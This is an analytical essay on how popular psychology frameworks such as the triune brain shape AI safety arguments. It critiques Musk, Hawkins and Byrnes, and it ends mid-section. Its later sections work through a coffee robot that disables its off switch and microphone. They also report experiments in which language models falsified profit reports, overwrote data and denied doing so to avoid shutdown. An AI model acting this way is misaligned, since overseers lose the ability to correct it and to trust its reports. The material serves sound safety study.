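# How popular psychology frameworks shape proposals for building safe minds

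## How psychology reaches AI design

People who design AI systems or write about their safety often take their ideas about the mind from popular psychology, such as a reptile brain under a rational cortex, a pyramid of needs, or a ladder of moral stages. Sometimes they only borrow a name for a piece of software. At other times they design software around one of these ideas or use it to predict how a machine will behave.

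In August 2024, Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* that the human mind has primitive "limbic elements" that even reptiles have, and above them a cortex that thinks and plans. He argued that the cortex is much smarter but works mostly for the limbic system, finding it food and sex, and that phones and laptops already form a third layer that works for both. So an AI might, in what Musk called a benign scenario, simply be trying to keep the human limbic system happy. He argued similarly in an earlier interview, the podcast's *Elon Musk* of November 2019, that because a clever cortex and a dim limbic system get along well, there is "room for optimism" that a superintelligent layer could live peacefully with both.

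Musk hedged both times, and in 2019 he also called for a government agency to oversee AI. But his limited optimism comes from this picture of the brain. If the picture is wrong, there is no known case of a smart layer peacefully serving a stupid one. His limbic category is also rather flexible. When Fridman objected in 2024 that people want power as well, Musk replied that this was probably limbic too. A minute later he allowed that some goals, such as understanding the universe, are "fairly cerebral", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cortex takes its goals from the limbic system.

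### Popular psychology and psychology

Musk's layered brain is a popular psychology framework, a simple, widely known scheme of how the mind is built or how it grows. Most people meet these frameworks in a textbook, a bestseller or a training course. Each framework is based on a source theory, a psychological or brain theory that someone seriously proposed. The source theory for Musk's layered brain is the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's "triune brain", which holds that evolution added three layers in turn.

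Research psychologists have to define a term so that other people can measure it, and then specify the subjects and tasks for which a result holds. Most of that detail is lost once the idea becomes a diagram. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others, is a good example because it is a respected research topic. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to predict that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she was out of the room when Anne moved it. In the harder Ice Cream Van test, the child has to work out what one person believes about another person's belief. Psychologists distinguish between the two tests, but Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Incomplete Bridge*, found AI researchers treating them as equivalent measures of a single ability.

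In *50 Great Myths of Popular Psychology*, Lilienfeld, Lynn and colleagues (2010) describe a "popular psychology industry" of self-help books, talk shows, films, magazines and websites, which they judge to contain at least as much misinformation as information. Most of their fifty myths flatly contradict the research, while others exaggerate a kernel of truth. Two take the form of a framework: that some people are left-brained and others right-brained, and that the dying pass through a universal series of psychological stages. They think such myths convince people because they fit a broader idea of human nature that already seems plausible. They also cite surveys in which many beginning psychology students, and even some psychology professors, believed such myths.

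Popular ideas about psychology can be true. Most people think that happy employees get more work done, for example, and Lilienfeld and colleagues report that research supports this. Several of the frameworks that AI designers use began as academic theories based on observations and experiments: Jean Piaget's stages of children's thinking, Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, and dual-process theory, which separates fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Other researchers have disputed and revised these theories for decades, but AI proposals usually use the simplified classroom versions. A proposal can therefore go wrong because the original theory is wrong or because the classroom version misstates a theory that is reasonably well supported, and these problems need different fixes.

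### Why designers borrow, and where they find the ideas

The best reason to borrow from psychology is that human beings are the only known example of general intelligence, so anyone who wants to build another will look to them. Ren and Xia (2024), in *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence*, make the case on engineering grounds, noting that the brain uses little energy, learns from experience, copes with noisy information and applies what it has learned to new situations, all of which have been hard to achieve in machines. Such borrowing has worked before. The perceptron of 1958, an ancestor of today's neural networks, came out of psychology, and research on how people attend to one voice among many had some influence on the "attention" mechanism in current language models.

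With the human mind as the only example, we cannot tell which of its features intelligence requires and which are accidents of our ancestry. Some hopes for brain-inspired AI also concern safety. Ren and Xia suggest that modelling AI on biology can make it more trustworthy and closer to human values. They list interpretability among the advantages of brain-inspired systems but later name opacity as a drawback, so resembling a brain apparently does not guarantee that people can see what a system is doing.

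People who design AI systems usually get their psychology from textbooks, management training and bestsellers rather than from journals. Introductory textbooks are the first source for many, and they can keep an idea in circulation long after specialists have dropped it, as psychologists found when they surveyed textbook accounts of brain evolution. Management training has been another source, notably for the pyramid named after Abraham Maslow, who did not draw it. *A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 227 papers, cites Daniel Kahneman's 2011 bestseller for the distinction between "System 1" and "System 2". It also reports that researchers still use the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into sixteen types, although the criticisms it cites of the questionnaire's validity and reliability date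 from 1989 and 1993.

Because psychology looks like common sense, an engineer who would never guess about chemistry may feel free to guess how motivation works. The Association for Psychological Science's *Psychology's Image Problem* describes the idea that psychology is common sense as a stubborn misconception, since many of the field's findings contradict intuition.

Jiang and colleagues have the best numbers on how published AI research cites psychology. They began with 25,843 papers from seven leading AI venues, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, and kept the 3,962 that mentioned language models (the programs behind chatbots) in the title or abstract. About a quarter of these, 1,006, cited at least one psychology publication. Dual-process theory had the most citations, 434, followed by theory of mind with 309. These figures measure citation more than use. An AI model matched psychology papers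 to theories from their titles and abstracts, and any AI paper that cited a matching work counted toward the theory, whether or not it discussed the theory. Plenty of the borrowing is also routine and sound. For example, the two most cited psychology papers concern statistics for checking whether human raters agree.

Jiang and colleagues then looked closely at theory of mind and found four kinds of misuse. Researchers grouped different abilities under one name, cited a few famous studies but passed over more relevant ones, misread findings or left out the caveats, and cited other AI papers instead of the psychology. The last of these is a separate route from psychology into AI design. Once one AI paper has summarised a theory, later papers can cite the summary and repeat its mistakes, producing what Jiang and colleagues call a "consensus of misreading". They do not say how often each misuse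 occurs, so their list can't be used as a failure rate. Their own paper also leaves out caveats. Among theories that deserve more use in AI, it recommends Piaget's four stages as a guide to training and a measure of a model's "cognitive maturity", in a paragraph that mentions none of the objections to them.

The survey covers only peer-reviewed papers. Many arguments about AI safety first appear on online forums, on blogs and in podcasts, where a catchy line about the reptile brain can circulate for years without a psychologist examining it. Musk used much the same line in 2024 as he had in 2019.

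### How people make these systems

What a borrowed idea can do depends on how developers build and train an AI system, and a few terms recur throughout.

A language model is a program that takes some text and predicts what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which gives it a broad command of language and of what people tend to write, but doesn't specialize it for a particular task. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on ten thousand courteous replies to customers, for instance, will make its own replies more like them.

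In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores instead of examples to copy. A rule called the reward function scores what the system does, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For a chess program, the reward function can be a single line of code that gives one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Nobody can write such a line for "a helpful answer", so chatbot developers ask people which answers they prefer and train a second model to predict those preferences. The second model scores the chatbot's outputs, and training pushes the chatbot toward outputs with higher scores. Liu and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", by which an animal repeats behaviour that had satisfying results. They call the analogy loose because an optimisation algorithm adjusts the system, and the algorithm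 doesn't depend on the system feeling satisfied.

Alignment is the effort to make a system pursue what people intend, or at least behave acceptably by human standards. Much of the difficulty is that a system can get a high score without producing a good result. For instance, a chatbot may learn to flatter users because flattery scores well. Researchers call this reward hacking.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with some independence. The idea dates from the 1980s. Today an agent is usually a language model with software that lets it search, run programs, send messages and respond to the results.

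Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to find the same means useful. Suppose one agent has to catalogue an archive and another has to design a cheaper battery. Both will fail if someone switches them off, and both could probably do better with more computers, so each has a reason to stay running even if it has no fear of death. In animals, self-preservation goes together with innate drives, which are built-in sources of motivation such as hunger or fear. Someone who assumes that minds work like those of animals will look for the drive behind the behaviour, and may conclude that a machine without the drive is safe. Several of the disputes over applying models of the brain to AI are about whether that inference works.

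### Five roles for a borrowed framework

A framework can do any of five jobs in a proposal about AI. The examples here are invented.

- As a label, it names something that engineers would have built anyway. A programmer calls the quick, cheap half of a search tool "the gut" and the slow half "the head".
- As a design plan, it settles what the parts are and how they connect. A robotics company builds three stacked controllers because its founder has read that the human brain has three layers.
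- As a measure, it supplies a test and a scale. Researchers give their chatbot a questionnaire meant for job applicants and announce that it is an introvert.
- As a training target, it defines the behaviour that training should produce. A developer fine-tunes a model on answers that graders placed at the highest stage of moral growth.
- As a premise, it carries part of an argument. A columnist writes that fear lives in an old part of the brain, that computers have no such part, and that a computer will therefore never resist a shutdown.

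How much a false theory matters depends on which of these roles it plays. The search tool would return the same results if its gut and head were renamed "module A" and "module B", whatever psychologists decide about intuition. But labels can mislead readers. In psychology, attention means selective mental focus, while in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, it means a calculation of how much weight to give each piece of text. Liu and colleagues warn that the shared word leads people to read intentions into arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues add that explanations of a model's behaviour in terms of human attention tend to come after the fact and do not help predict what the model will do next.

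Engineers can answer many questions about a design plan by testing the machine itself. A mistaken theory may still inspire a machine that works, in which case the mistake matters mainly to historians. But the machine's success doesn't show whether the part borrowed from psychology contributed to it. Engineers can find out with an ablation, an experiment in which they remove or scramble one component and see whether performance drops.

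In *Brain-inspired AI Agent*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2024) match the modules of an agent to regions of the brain: planning to the prefrontal cortex, memory to the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and emotion to the amygdala and anterior cingulate cortex. They hope that an agent with this layout will come close to human cognition, and they aim to test it on general tasks. But they listed the functions first and then looked for brain areas associated with each. They match the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to three separate modules, for decision-making, reasoning and optimisation. It is therefore hard to say what the brain contributed to the division into modules, and the brain regions may largely be labels for functions already chosen.

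A theory has to meet a higher standard when it is used for measurement, because a score means nothing unless the test captures the trait in the subject taking it. Psychologists call this construct validity, and a test that has it for children or job applicants may lack it for software. In 2024 studies that Liu and colleagues discuss, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved about 75% of false-belief tasks, roughly the level of a six-year-old. Some researchers saw this as emerging reasoning about other minds, while others suspected pattern matching because small changes in wording could make the results much worse. Newer models may well score higher on the same test, but that would not settle whether they reason about other minds.

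A psychological theory can be useful as a training target even if it is wrong about human beings. Liu and colleagues mention work by Dan and colleagues (2025), who added a term to a dialogue model's training that rewards consistency with a profile on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Whether this succeeds depends on how the model behaves in conversations unlike the training examples, and on whether that behaviour is worth having. Similarly, a stage theory of morality could be wrong about how children develop and still rank answers in an order that developers have good reason to like, but they would not be justified in calling the result a more mature mind.

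Engineers can test a robot with three controllers whether or not the brain theory behind it is true. Musk's argument about superintelligence uses a brain theory as a premise, and we have to rely on that theory because nobody can yet run a superintelligence to test the conclusion. If the theory is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer gives us a reason to believe it.

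Borrowed terms also turn from labels into explanations, usually without anyone pointing this out. Calling a language model's quick first answer "System 1" only labels it. But in separate 2024 papers that Jiang and colleagues discuss, Echterhoff, Koo and their colleagues argued that the models' biases may stem from unconscious processes that parallel System 1 in people. That explanation works only if something inside the model corresponds to System 1.

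## The triune brain and Jeff Hawkins's argument that a machine cortex would be safe

Musk's "limbic elements" go back to Paul MacLean, an American physician and brain researcher who named the limbic system in 1952. MacLean had treated traumatised soldiers in the Pacific during the Second World War, and he became preoccupied with how people could be so bright and so foolish at once. To explain this, he proposed in 1959 that each of us has three brains, which evolved one after another and now struggle for control. He began calling this the triune brain in the early 1970s.

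### MacLean's three layers

In MacLean's account, the oldest layer of the brain is the reptilian complex. It consists mainly of the basal ganglia, a cluster of structures near the base of the forebrain, though many accounts add the brainstem. MacLean credited it with habits he associated with lizards, namely claiming and patrolling territory, hunting, courting and threatening rivals. Early mammals then supposedly evolved the limbic system around it, including the amygdala, hypothalamus and hippocampus. MacLean thought this layer gave mammals their emotions, care for their young and play. The neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the brain, came last and brought language, planning and abstract thought.

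MacLean thought that the brain's three layers evolved in sequence and that each was still a semi-independent mind, with "its own sense of time and space and its own memory", as Ben Thomas recounts in Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*. Everyone would then have three separate centres of experience, which is much stranger than what most people mean when they talk about their lizard brain.

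MacLean tested the idea by removing one supposed brain at a time from animals and watching what changed. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* describes an apparent success, in which a male monkey stopped making aggressive gestures at its own reflection after MacLean cut out its "lizard brain". This shows that the monkey needed that tissue to make the gesture, but not that the tissue was inherited from reptiles or had worked as a separate brain. MacLean's critics complained that he seemed to be trying to confirm the theory and that his results had other explanations.

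The astronomer Carl Sagan heard MacLean speak at a conference in 1971 and wrote to him afterwards. Sagan compared the three brains to Plato's division of society, and suggested that if the theory was right, people might be able to confirm it by introspection or with a psychotropic drug. He then included the theory in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), a book on the evolution of intelligence that won a Pulitzer Prize. Sagan presented it as speculation, but it spread as fact. MacLean later wrote that one of the worst things in the world was to be discovered by the popular media. He didn't publish his own full statement of the theory, a long academic book, until 1990, and by then neuroscientists knew that many of its ideas were wrong.

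### Why comparative neurobiologists reject the theory

Comparative neurobiologists, who study how brains differ between species, object to two claims, which Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) distinguish in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. The first is that evolution added newer brain structures on top of older ones. The second is that the newer structures gave animals newer and more complex abilities, such as flexible behaviour and language. The paper reports that specialists in the evolution of nervous systems unanimously reject this picture.

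All vertebrates have a forebrain, a midbrain and a hindbrain, though how far each part has grown or changed varies between species. Jawed fish had basal ganglia long before reptiles existed, so the structures MacLean called the reptilian complex did not originate with reptiles. Reptiles also have a limbic system, so it did not first appear in mammals.

The neocortex is a modified version of the pallium, a region that reptiles also have, although it looks like a better candidate for a new layer because only mammals have one in its familiar form. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of essays on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, cites the neuroscientist Paul Cisek as showing that the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three of MacLean's layers. In our line of descent, their pallium later divided into the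 neocortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, even though MacLean put the hippocampus and the neocortex in different layers and eras.

Evolution generally alters the parts an animal already has rather than adding new parts on top of old ones. An elephant's trunk, for example, is a lengthened snout. Lizards and humans descend from a common ancestor, and their brains have been evolving for equally long. Even if the human brain were built in layers, a living lizard's brain would be a poor guide to the lowest one.

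MacLean's division of labour is also wrong. Many reptiles form family bonds and look after their young, which MacLean thought only mammals did, and many birds make tools or learn local dialects without a mammalian neocortex. Emotion involves much more of the brain than the limbic system, which also has many other functions. Thomas points out that the earliest mammals already had well-formed neocortices. This rules out MacLean's middle stage, in which early mammals had the limbic system but no neocortex yet. Thomas infers that some high-level thinking must be older than mammals, but this doesn't quite follow, because the existence of a structure doesn't tell us what its owner could think about.

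The size of the human cortex could still matter. Byrnes compares species by the share of the brain taken up by the telencephalon, the front part, which includes the cortex and some neighbouring structures. It makes up 87% of a human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. The pattern is suggestive, and he thinks we can learn something about flexible intelligence from it. But these are differences of proportion, and certain parrots are close to chimpanzees, which would be odd if flexible intelligence came from a layer that only mammals have.

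People have impulses that conflict with their plans, and they share some of those impulses with other animals. The McGill writer allows that the lizard brain can be a useful metaphor for a patient trying to understand an urge. It may do little harm as a label, but problems start when someone uses the anatomy to infer what a mind without a lizard brain would be like.

### The layered brain in psychology textbooks

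To find out how common the mistake was among psychologists, Cesario and colleagues sampled 20 introductory psychology textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. The biologist PZ Myers (2020) quotes their results in *Psychologists don't really believe that, do they?*. Fourteen of the books discussed the evolution of the brain. Twelve of those (86%) contained at least one inaccuracy based on the idea that the brain evolved in layers, and only two described brain evolution as comparative neurobiologists do.

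The quoted example comes from what Cesario and colleagues call the most widely used introductory textbook in the field. Its 2018 edition says that new brain systems sit on top of old ones "much as the Earth's landscape covers the old with the new". In this account, sharks have a brain for basic survival, rodents have one that adds emotion and more memory, and humans have one that adds foresight. The passage teaches MacLean's theory without using his name or his three Latinate labels.

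Myers, who spent his early career studying the nervous systems of fish, was taken aback that anyone still had to explain this to psychologists. His reaction is understandable, but the survey measured what textbooks print, which may differ from what research psychologists believe. A single inaccuracy was also enough to put a book among the twelve, so the 86% includes books with one careless sentence as well as books with whole chapters built on the idea. Still, a student who took introductory psychology in the 2010s and read about the evolution of the brain probably read the wrong version. Textbooks may have improved since then, but *Misinformation in Intro Psych Textbooks* describes a newer survey, of sixteen books sampled in 2018 and eighteen in 2023, which found that errors in general remained common.

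### Hawkins's argument

Jeff Hawkins designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, and later co-founded Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex in order to build intelligent machines. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins (2021) nevertheless keeps a two-layer version of the triune brain, in which the neocortex is the "new brain" and everything else is the "old brain". He writes that a crocodile has roughly our brain "without a proper neocortex". It can find its way around and care for its young, but it has nothing close to human intelligence.

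Hawkins thinks engineers can copy the neocortex because its circuitry looks much the same everywhere, whether a patch deals with sight, touch or language. That suggests the whole cortex uses a single method of learning, applied to different inputs. In blind people, the visual part of the cortex takes on other work, and people can learn computer programming even though evolution can't have specially prepared the cortex for it. In his theory, the cortex contains about 150,000 small columns of cells. Each learns its own models of things in the world, and the columns reach a joint conclusion by a kind of vote. Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn such a model of the world.

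His case against catastrophe follows from this view of the brain. Laid out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence is the work of the neocortex.
2. The neocortex learns a model of the world, and a model is like a map. It can show how to get somewhere, but it has no wish to go there.
3. The drives that make people dangerous, such as greed and the will to survive, come from the old brain.
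4. Engineers can build a machine neocortex without building an old brain. The machine will then have only the motivations that they choose to put in.

So an intelligent machine will not fight for its life or try to take over unless somebody designs it to.

Hawkins uses an imaginary conversation to illustrate how the neocortex supplies knowledge while the old brain supplies motivation. The old brain is hungry. The neocortex reports two places where there was food before, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. It attaches no value to either route. The old brain associates tigers with danger and floods the neocortex with chemicals that amount to an order to drop the second plan.

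Hawkins adds two practical arguments. The first is that builders will install safeguards, just as car makers install brakes that override a driver who is about to hit something. The second is that a runaway machine would have to do two things he thinks are improbable: accept one request and then ignore all later ones, and command enough of the world's resources to stop anyone from intervening. He asks why anyone would design such a machine.

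Hawkins's argument has strengths. It challenges the common assumption that a clever machine must want what clever animals want. In an August 2021 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Jeff Hawkins*, he traced the desire to live to evolution and observed that the hummingbird in his garden cares about its offspring without being very bright. It seems possible for a machine to model the world deeply without caring whether anyone switches it off, because knowing a lot about death doesn't by itself give a system a reason to avoid it.

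### What supplies the goals

Byrnes agrees with much of this. He divides the brain into a large part that learns and a small part that steers the learning, a scheme influenced partly by Hawkins. But he objects that Hawkins only proves the safety of a cortex by itself, which nobody plans to use because it would do nothing. Anybody who wants a machine to do useful work has to connect the cortex to some source of goals, and whether the combination is safe depends on that source and how it works. Hawkins says little about how to design it.

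Hawkins conceded the first half of this when Fridman pressed him. He said that an intelligent system needs more than the equivalent of a neocortex. It also needs a physical or virtual body, "some sort of goals", and some idea of what it shouldn't do. He called the question of how to build those in very interesting. He also had ambitious uses in mind, including thousands of machine engineers that would prepare Mars for human settlers. A machine that only answers questions, as a map does, might be a good deal safer and is probably the most defensible version of his proposal, but it isn't the kind of machine he described for Mars.

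Hawkins did not concede that the goals could go wrong by themselves. He told Fridman that a smart car would not one day tire of driving and decide to do something else. He argued that an artificial cortex can't start inventing purposes, just as a computer can't decide to add a register to its own processor. So he and Byrnes now agree that a working machine needs goals, but they disagree about whether having its designers choose those goals is enough to make it safe.

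Byrnes illustrates why it isn't enough with a program that earns reward whenever a certain bank balance goes up. A programmer who wanted to make money would naturally write this, and it would work well for a while. Then the program would become capable enough to discover that it can also raise the balance by borrowing, or by breaking into the bank's website. It would still be pursuing its original purpose, but with methods the programmer hadn't thought of. Byrnes adds that nobody yet knows how to write an innate drive that would reliably keep a very capable system under control, and that this includes the attractive option of a drive to do whatever its supervisor wants.

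He also finds a contradiction in the book. In chapter 10, Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values". In chapter 16, Hawkins writes that "we", meaning the model of ourselves in the neocortex, are trapped in a body largely under the control of "an ignorant brute, the old brain". He adds that we can use our intelligence to imagine a better future, but that the old brain could ruin everything. If the model has no values, it cannot prefer that future or resent the old brain for threatening it.

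Hawkins might answer that this is only a vivid way of writing, but it matters which part of the brain the aspiration comes from. Byrnes suspects that Hawkins assigns the motives people are proud of, such as wanting to understand the universe, to the cortex, and the embarrassing ones, such as hunger and lust, to the old brain. Byrnes thinks every motive, including curiosity, ultimately depends on the steering part. Musk ran into the same difficulty when he called some goals "fairly cerebral". If Hawkins wants a machine that seeks knowledge, he has to design its motivation after all.

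The book also describes how the neocortex can override the old brain, which Hawkins clearly thinks it should. Byrnes points out that this fits badly with the rest of the argument. If a person's learned plans can override the built-in drives that trained them, a machine's learned plans might override whatever its designers built in to train them.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates instrumental convergence with the well-known example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if somebody has switched it off.

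Byrnes applies the example to Hawkins's own design. The robot has an artificial cortex, which generates plans and predicts their results, and a much simpler component, which plays the role of the old brain and scores each plan by whether the coffee arrives. The owner walks up, intending to ask for tea instead. The cortex predicts that the robot will hear the request, its goal will change to tea, and nobody will get coffee. The simpler component's goal is still coffee, so it gives this future a low score. The cortex then finds a better plan. If the robot turns off its microphone, it won't hear the request and will deliver the coffee. This plan gets a high score, so the robot carries it out.

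A simple calculation shows that a robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even if it places no value on survival. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee if it stays on, and it predicts a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Suppose it can disable the switch, but the detour lowers its 90% chance by five percentage points. Its chance is then 85%, so it disables the switch. More generally, let q be its chance of success if it stays on, p the chance of a shutdown, and c the amount by which disabling the switch lowers q. Disabling the switch improves its chance of success whenever c is less than p × q.

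This also means that nobody has to design a machine to accept the first request and ignore the rest for it to resist a change of goal. The robot would willingly fetch tea once its owner had changed its goal, but until then it judges the proposed change by the goal it already has. Someone halfway through writing a novel would likewise not welcome an operation to remove the wish to write, even with a guarantee of perfect contentment afterwards.

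The same reasoning creates a problem for Hawkins's view of where the real danger lies. He told Fridman that he was "scared as hell" of self-replication, that nobody should ever build a self-replicating system, and that intelligence was "not risky at all". He was right that the two are different, but self-replication is another means to many goals. A program with a task to finish has a reason to leave a spare copy running in case someone stops the original. Hawkins thought that a factory able to build more factories was at least a century away, and he may be right, but a program can copy itself without a factory.

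The example's conclusion follows only if the robot can plan further ahead than its next movement, knows that it has an off switch and that people use it, and has some means of interfering. Its goal must also put no weight on obeying its owner. A coffee machine meets none of these conditions. Even when they all hold, the example shows only that the robot would have a reason to resist, not that it would succeed. Hawkins is more convincing when he doubts that a machine could seize most of the world's communications and factories, although hiding from one owner would be much easier.

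Byrnes supports giving the robot a better goal, such as fetching coffee unless someone tells it otherwise. But the robot may then have a reason to influence what people tell it, or to avoid finding out, and training may not install the exception exactly as intended. A car doesn't try to get around its automatic brakes, but a machine with a strong reason to reach its goal and a good understanding of its own construction might try to get around its safeguards. Builders would therefore have to make it want to keep the safeguards, which is again the problem of choosing its goals. These difficulties don't prove that the problem has no solution, but they do mean that leaving out the old brain doesn't solve it.

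### How much depends on the brain theory

Hawkins's argument would face a problem even if MacLean had been right that the brain has a reptilian layer under the limbic system and a goalless neocortex on top. Engineers who copied the neocortex would still need to give it something to do. The coffee robot would still turn off its microphone, because the example does not depend on when any part of the brain evolved.

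The evidence shows that MacLean was wrong, and some of what Hawkins says fails for that reason. The neocortex isn't a new organ that evolution added to a crocodile's brain, and it doesn't produce intelligence alone, since the thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and hippocampus all contribute. Hawkins could fix this fairly easily by dropping the talk of old and new brains and saying that engineers should copy the parts that learn about the world and leave out the parts that supply the drives. That is a reasonable hypothesis about how a brain works, and Byrnes holds a version of it while calling MacLean's theory "rubbish". But the revised argument, like the original, claims that nobody needs to build dangerous drives. That claim fails because useful machines need goals, and many goals give a capable machine a reason to protect itself.

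Musk's argument depends more heavily on the triune brain theory than Hawkins's does, because the layered brain is Musk's only example of an intelligent layer coexisting without conflict with a less intelligent one. Hawkins uses the brain mainly to distinguish knowing from wanting, and that distinction doesn't depend on the idea of a reptilian brain.

The false picture of the brain may still harm Hawkins's reasoning. A reader who associates danger with old, animal parts of the brain will look for those parts in the machine, find none, and stop looking for danger. The picture of a rational new brain controlled by a primitive old one also makes it easy to overlook that the new brain seems to have desires of its own. These are guesses about how the argument persuades people, and they would be hard to test. The AI researcher Yann LeCun also expects designers to choose a machine's built-in drives,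 but he doesn't rely on the idea of a reptilian brain.

### Language models under threat of shutdown

The coffee robot is a thought experiment. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined what existing language models do when their instructions say they may be shut down or replaced. The idea came partly from Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but the measurements don't depend on that theory.

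In their first experiment, Lu and colleagues put a model in charge of a company's accounts. They instructed it to add up the revenue and expenses in a set of files and report the net profit to the board. They also told it that the board would decommission it after consecutive losses, and that nobody would monitor what it did to the raw data. The company made money in 2020 and 2021 and lost money in the next three years. The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.5 and a large version of Qwen3.

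Every report for the two profitable years was accurate. By 2024, the third year of losses, the models reported a false profit in 14 of the 20 runs, and in nine of those they also overwrote the original data. When the models were asked in a later message whether they had altered anything, GLM-4.5 admitted it and the other three denied it. Gemini's written reasoning before its denial included the line "I had to, or I would have been decommissioned". Lu and colleagues then added a warning that unfair work would also lead to dismissal. This stopped GLM-4.5, but Gemini still falsified reports in all five runs and DeepSeek in four of five.

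These are striking results from a small experiment, but it lacks an important comparison. The threat was present in every run, so we don't know how often the models would have invented a profit for a disappointed board if their own position had been secure. Their written reasoning often mentions keeping the job, which suggests that the threat mattered, but we can't tell how much. The instructions also practically pointed the models to the unguarded data.

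The accounting agent also differs from the coffee robot, which stays on in order to do its task. The agent gave up its task of reporting the true figures in order to stay on. This could be described as a long-term plan to keep serving the board, but it looks at least as much like the behaviour of a frightened employee, and language models learn from text that includes plenty of frightened employees.

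For a broader test, Lu and colleagues built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 scenarios. They combined 20 fields of work, ten roles for an AI and five kinds of crisis, such as bankruptcy or the arrival of a better competitor. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then wrote the stories. The researchers told it to stress that the harmful action would be hard to detect and not to mention any bad consequences. Each story ends in a choice between a lawful action that may get the AI shut down and a harmful one that will preserve it. Human annotators judged 84.4% of the scenarios valid, and the researchers revised the rest.

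The researchers tested 20 models, three times each. They asked every model for both the "superficial thoughts" it would show to users and the "true inner thoughts that will not be known by anyone". The two answers often differed widely. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its supposedly private ones. For Grok-4, the figures were 2.7% and 68.2%. Claude Opus 4.1 chose harm privately in only 2.9% of cases, although it refused to answer about a third of the time. One of OpenAI's open models refused nearly everything.

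Asking a model for its secret thoughts, in a story about an AI in danger, invites it to write a character with something to hide, so its private answers are not necessarily more truthful than its public ones. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal what a model really thinks. They observe that asking for inner thoughts can turn a model's answers malicious, and count this as further evidence of the misbehaviour, but the request could equally be helping to cause it. One version of Qwen3 showed the reverse pattern, choosing harm in 25.3% of its public answers and 1.3% of its private ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that asking for private thoughts uncovers a hidden motive.

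A simpler version of the test supports this doubt. For three small models the researchers also asked for one choice, with no division into public and private. They then repeated the question with a message which said that the most important thing was to fulfil the mission, and that after a shutdown the model would be a "useless entity". The share of harmful choices changed a great deal:

| Model | "Inner" answer, when asked for two | Single choice | Single choice, with the message about the mission |
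|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8% | 8.2% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.9% | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 6.3% | 14.1% |

So the headline rates depend heavily on how one asks. To check whether the list of options was responsible, the researchers removed it for 50 scenarios and five larger models. Between 70% and 94% of the answers were still harmful, but this test kept the request for inner thoughts. The rise in the last column is more relevant to the coffee argument, since the models were more likely to protect themselves when the message stressed the task. But the message also stressed how unpleasant it is to be switched off, so we can't tell which part had the effect.

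Lu and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity in the three small models that distinguished self-preserving answers from others, and they strengthened or weakened it while the models were writing. In Qwen3-8B, the rate of harmful choices was 8.8% without the change, 29.2% with the pattern strengthened and 3.1% with it weakened. In the Llama model, the rate stayed between 2.5% and 4.7%. This is better evidence than a model's description of itself, because the researchers changed the internal activity and the behaviour changed as a result. But they had found the pattern by prompting the models to express self-preservation, and a model that can write a self-preserving character presumably needs some internal pattern for doing so. They say they aren't trying to show that models have personalities.

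This behaviour is a problem for Hawkins because it appeared without anyone copying an old brain. The models learned from human writing and from training that rewards finished tasks, and Lu and colleagues name both as possible causes. Hawkins could object that these systems are nothing like a machine cortex. Kirkus Reviews quotes the line "Nothing we call AI today is intelligent" from his book, and a machine that learned about the world by moving through it might pick up fewer human habits. That objection would protect his claim about the cortex, but the claim would then exclude the systems people use. His broader assurance that such behaviour appears only if designers go out of their way to produce it looks much weaker.

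The experiments don't settle whether any of these models has a drive to survive. A better test would vary whether staying on helps with the task. In one version, a shutdown would leave the work undone, and in another, a replacement would finish it just as well. A model that resisted only in the first version would be behaving like the coffee robot. If it resisted in both, it would more likely be imitating human self-preservation or acting on some drive acquired in training. The researchers would also need to include runs with no threat and leave out the invitation to confess a secret.

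## Steven Byrnes's two-part brain model for AI safety

Hawkins said little about what should give a machine cortex its goals. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, works mainly on that question. He expects someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and plans roughly as a brain does, quite possibly within a decade or two. He would prefer that everyone stop working out how to build it until safety research has caught up.

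In Byrnes's model, more than 90% of the human brain by volume belongs to a Learning Subsystem, which is useless at first and has to learn everything it does. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a Steering Subsystem that works from birth. It runs some behaviour by itself and sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other signals that shape what it learns.

### Learning from scratch

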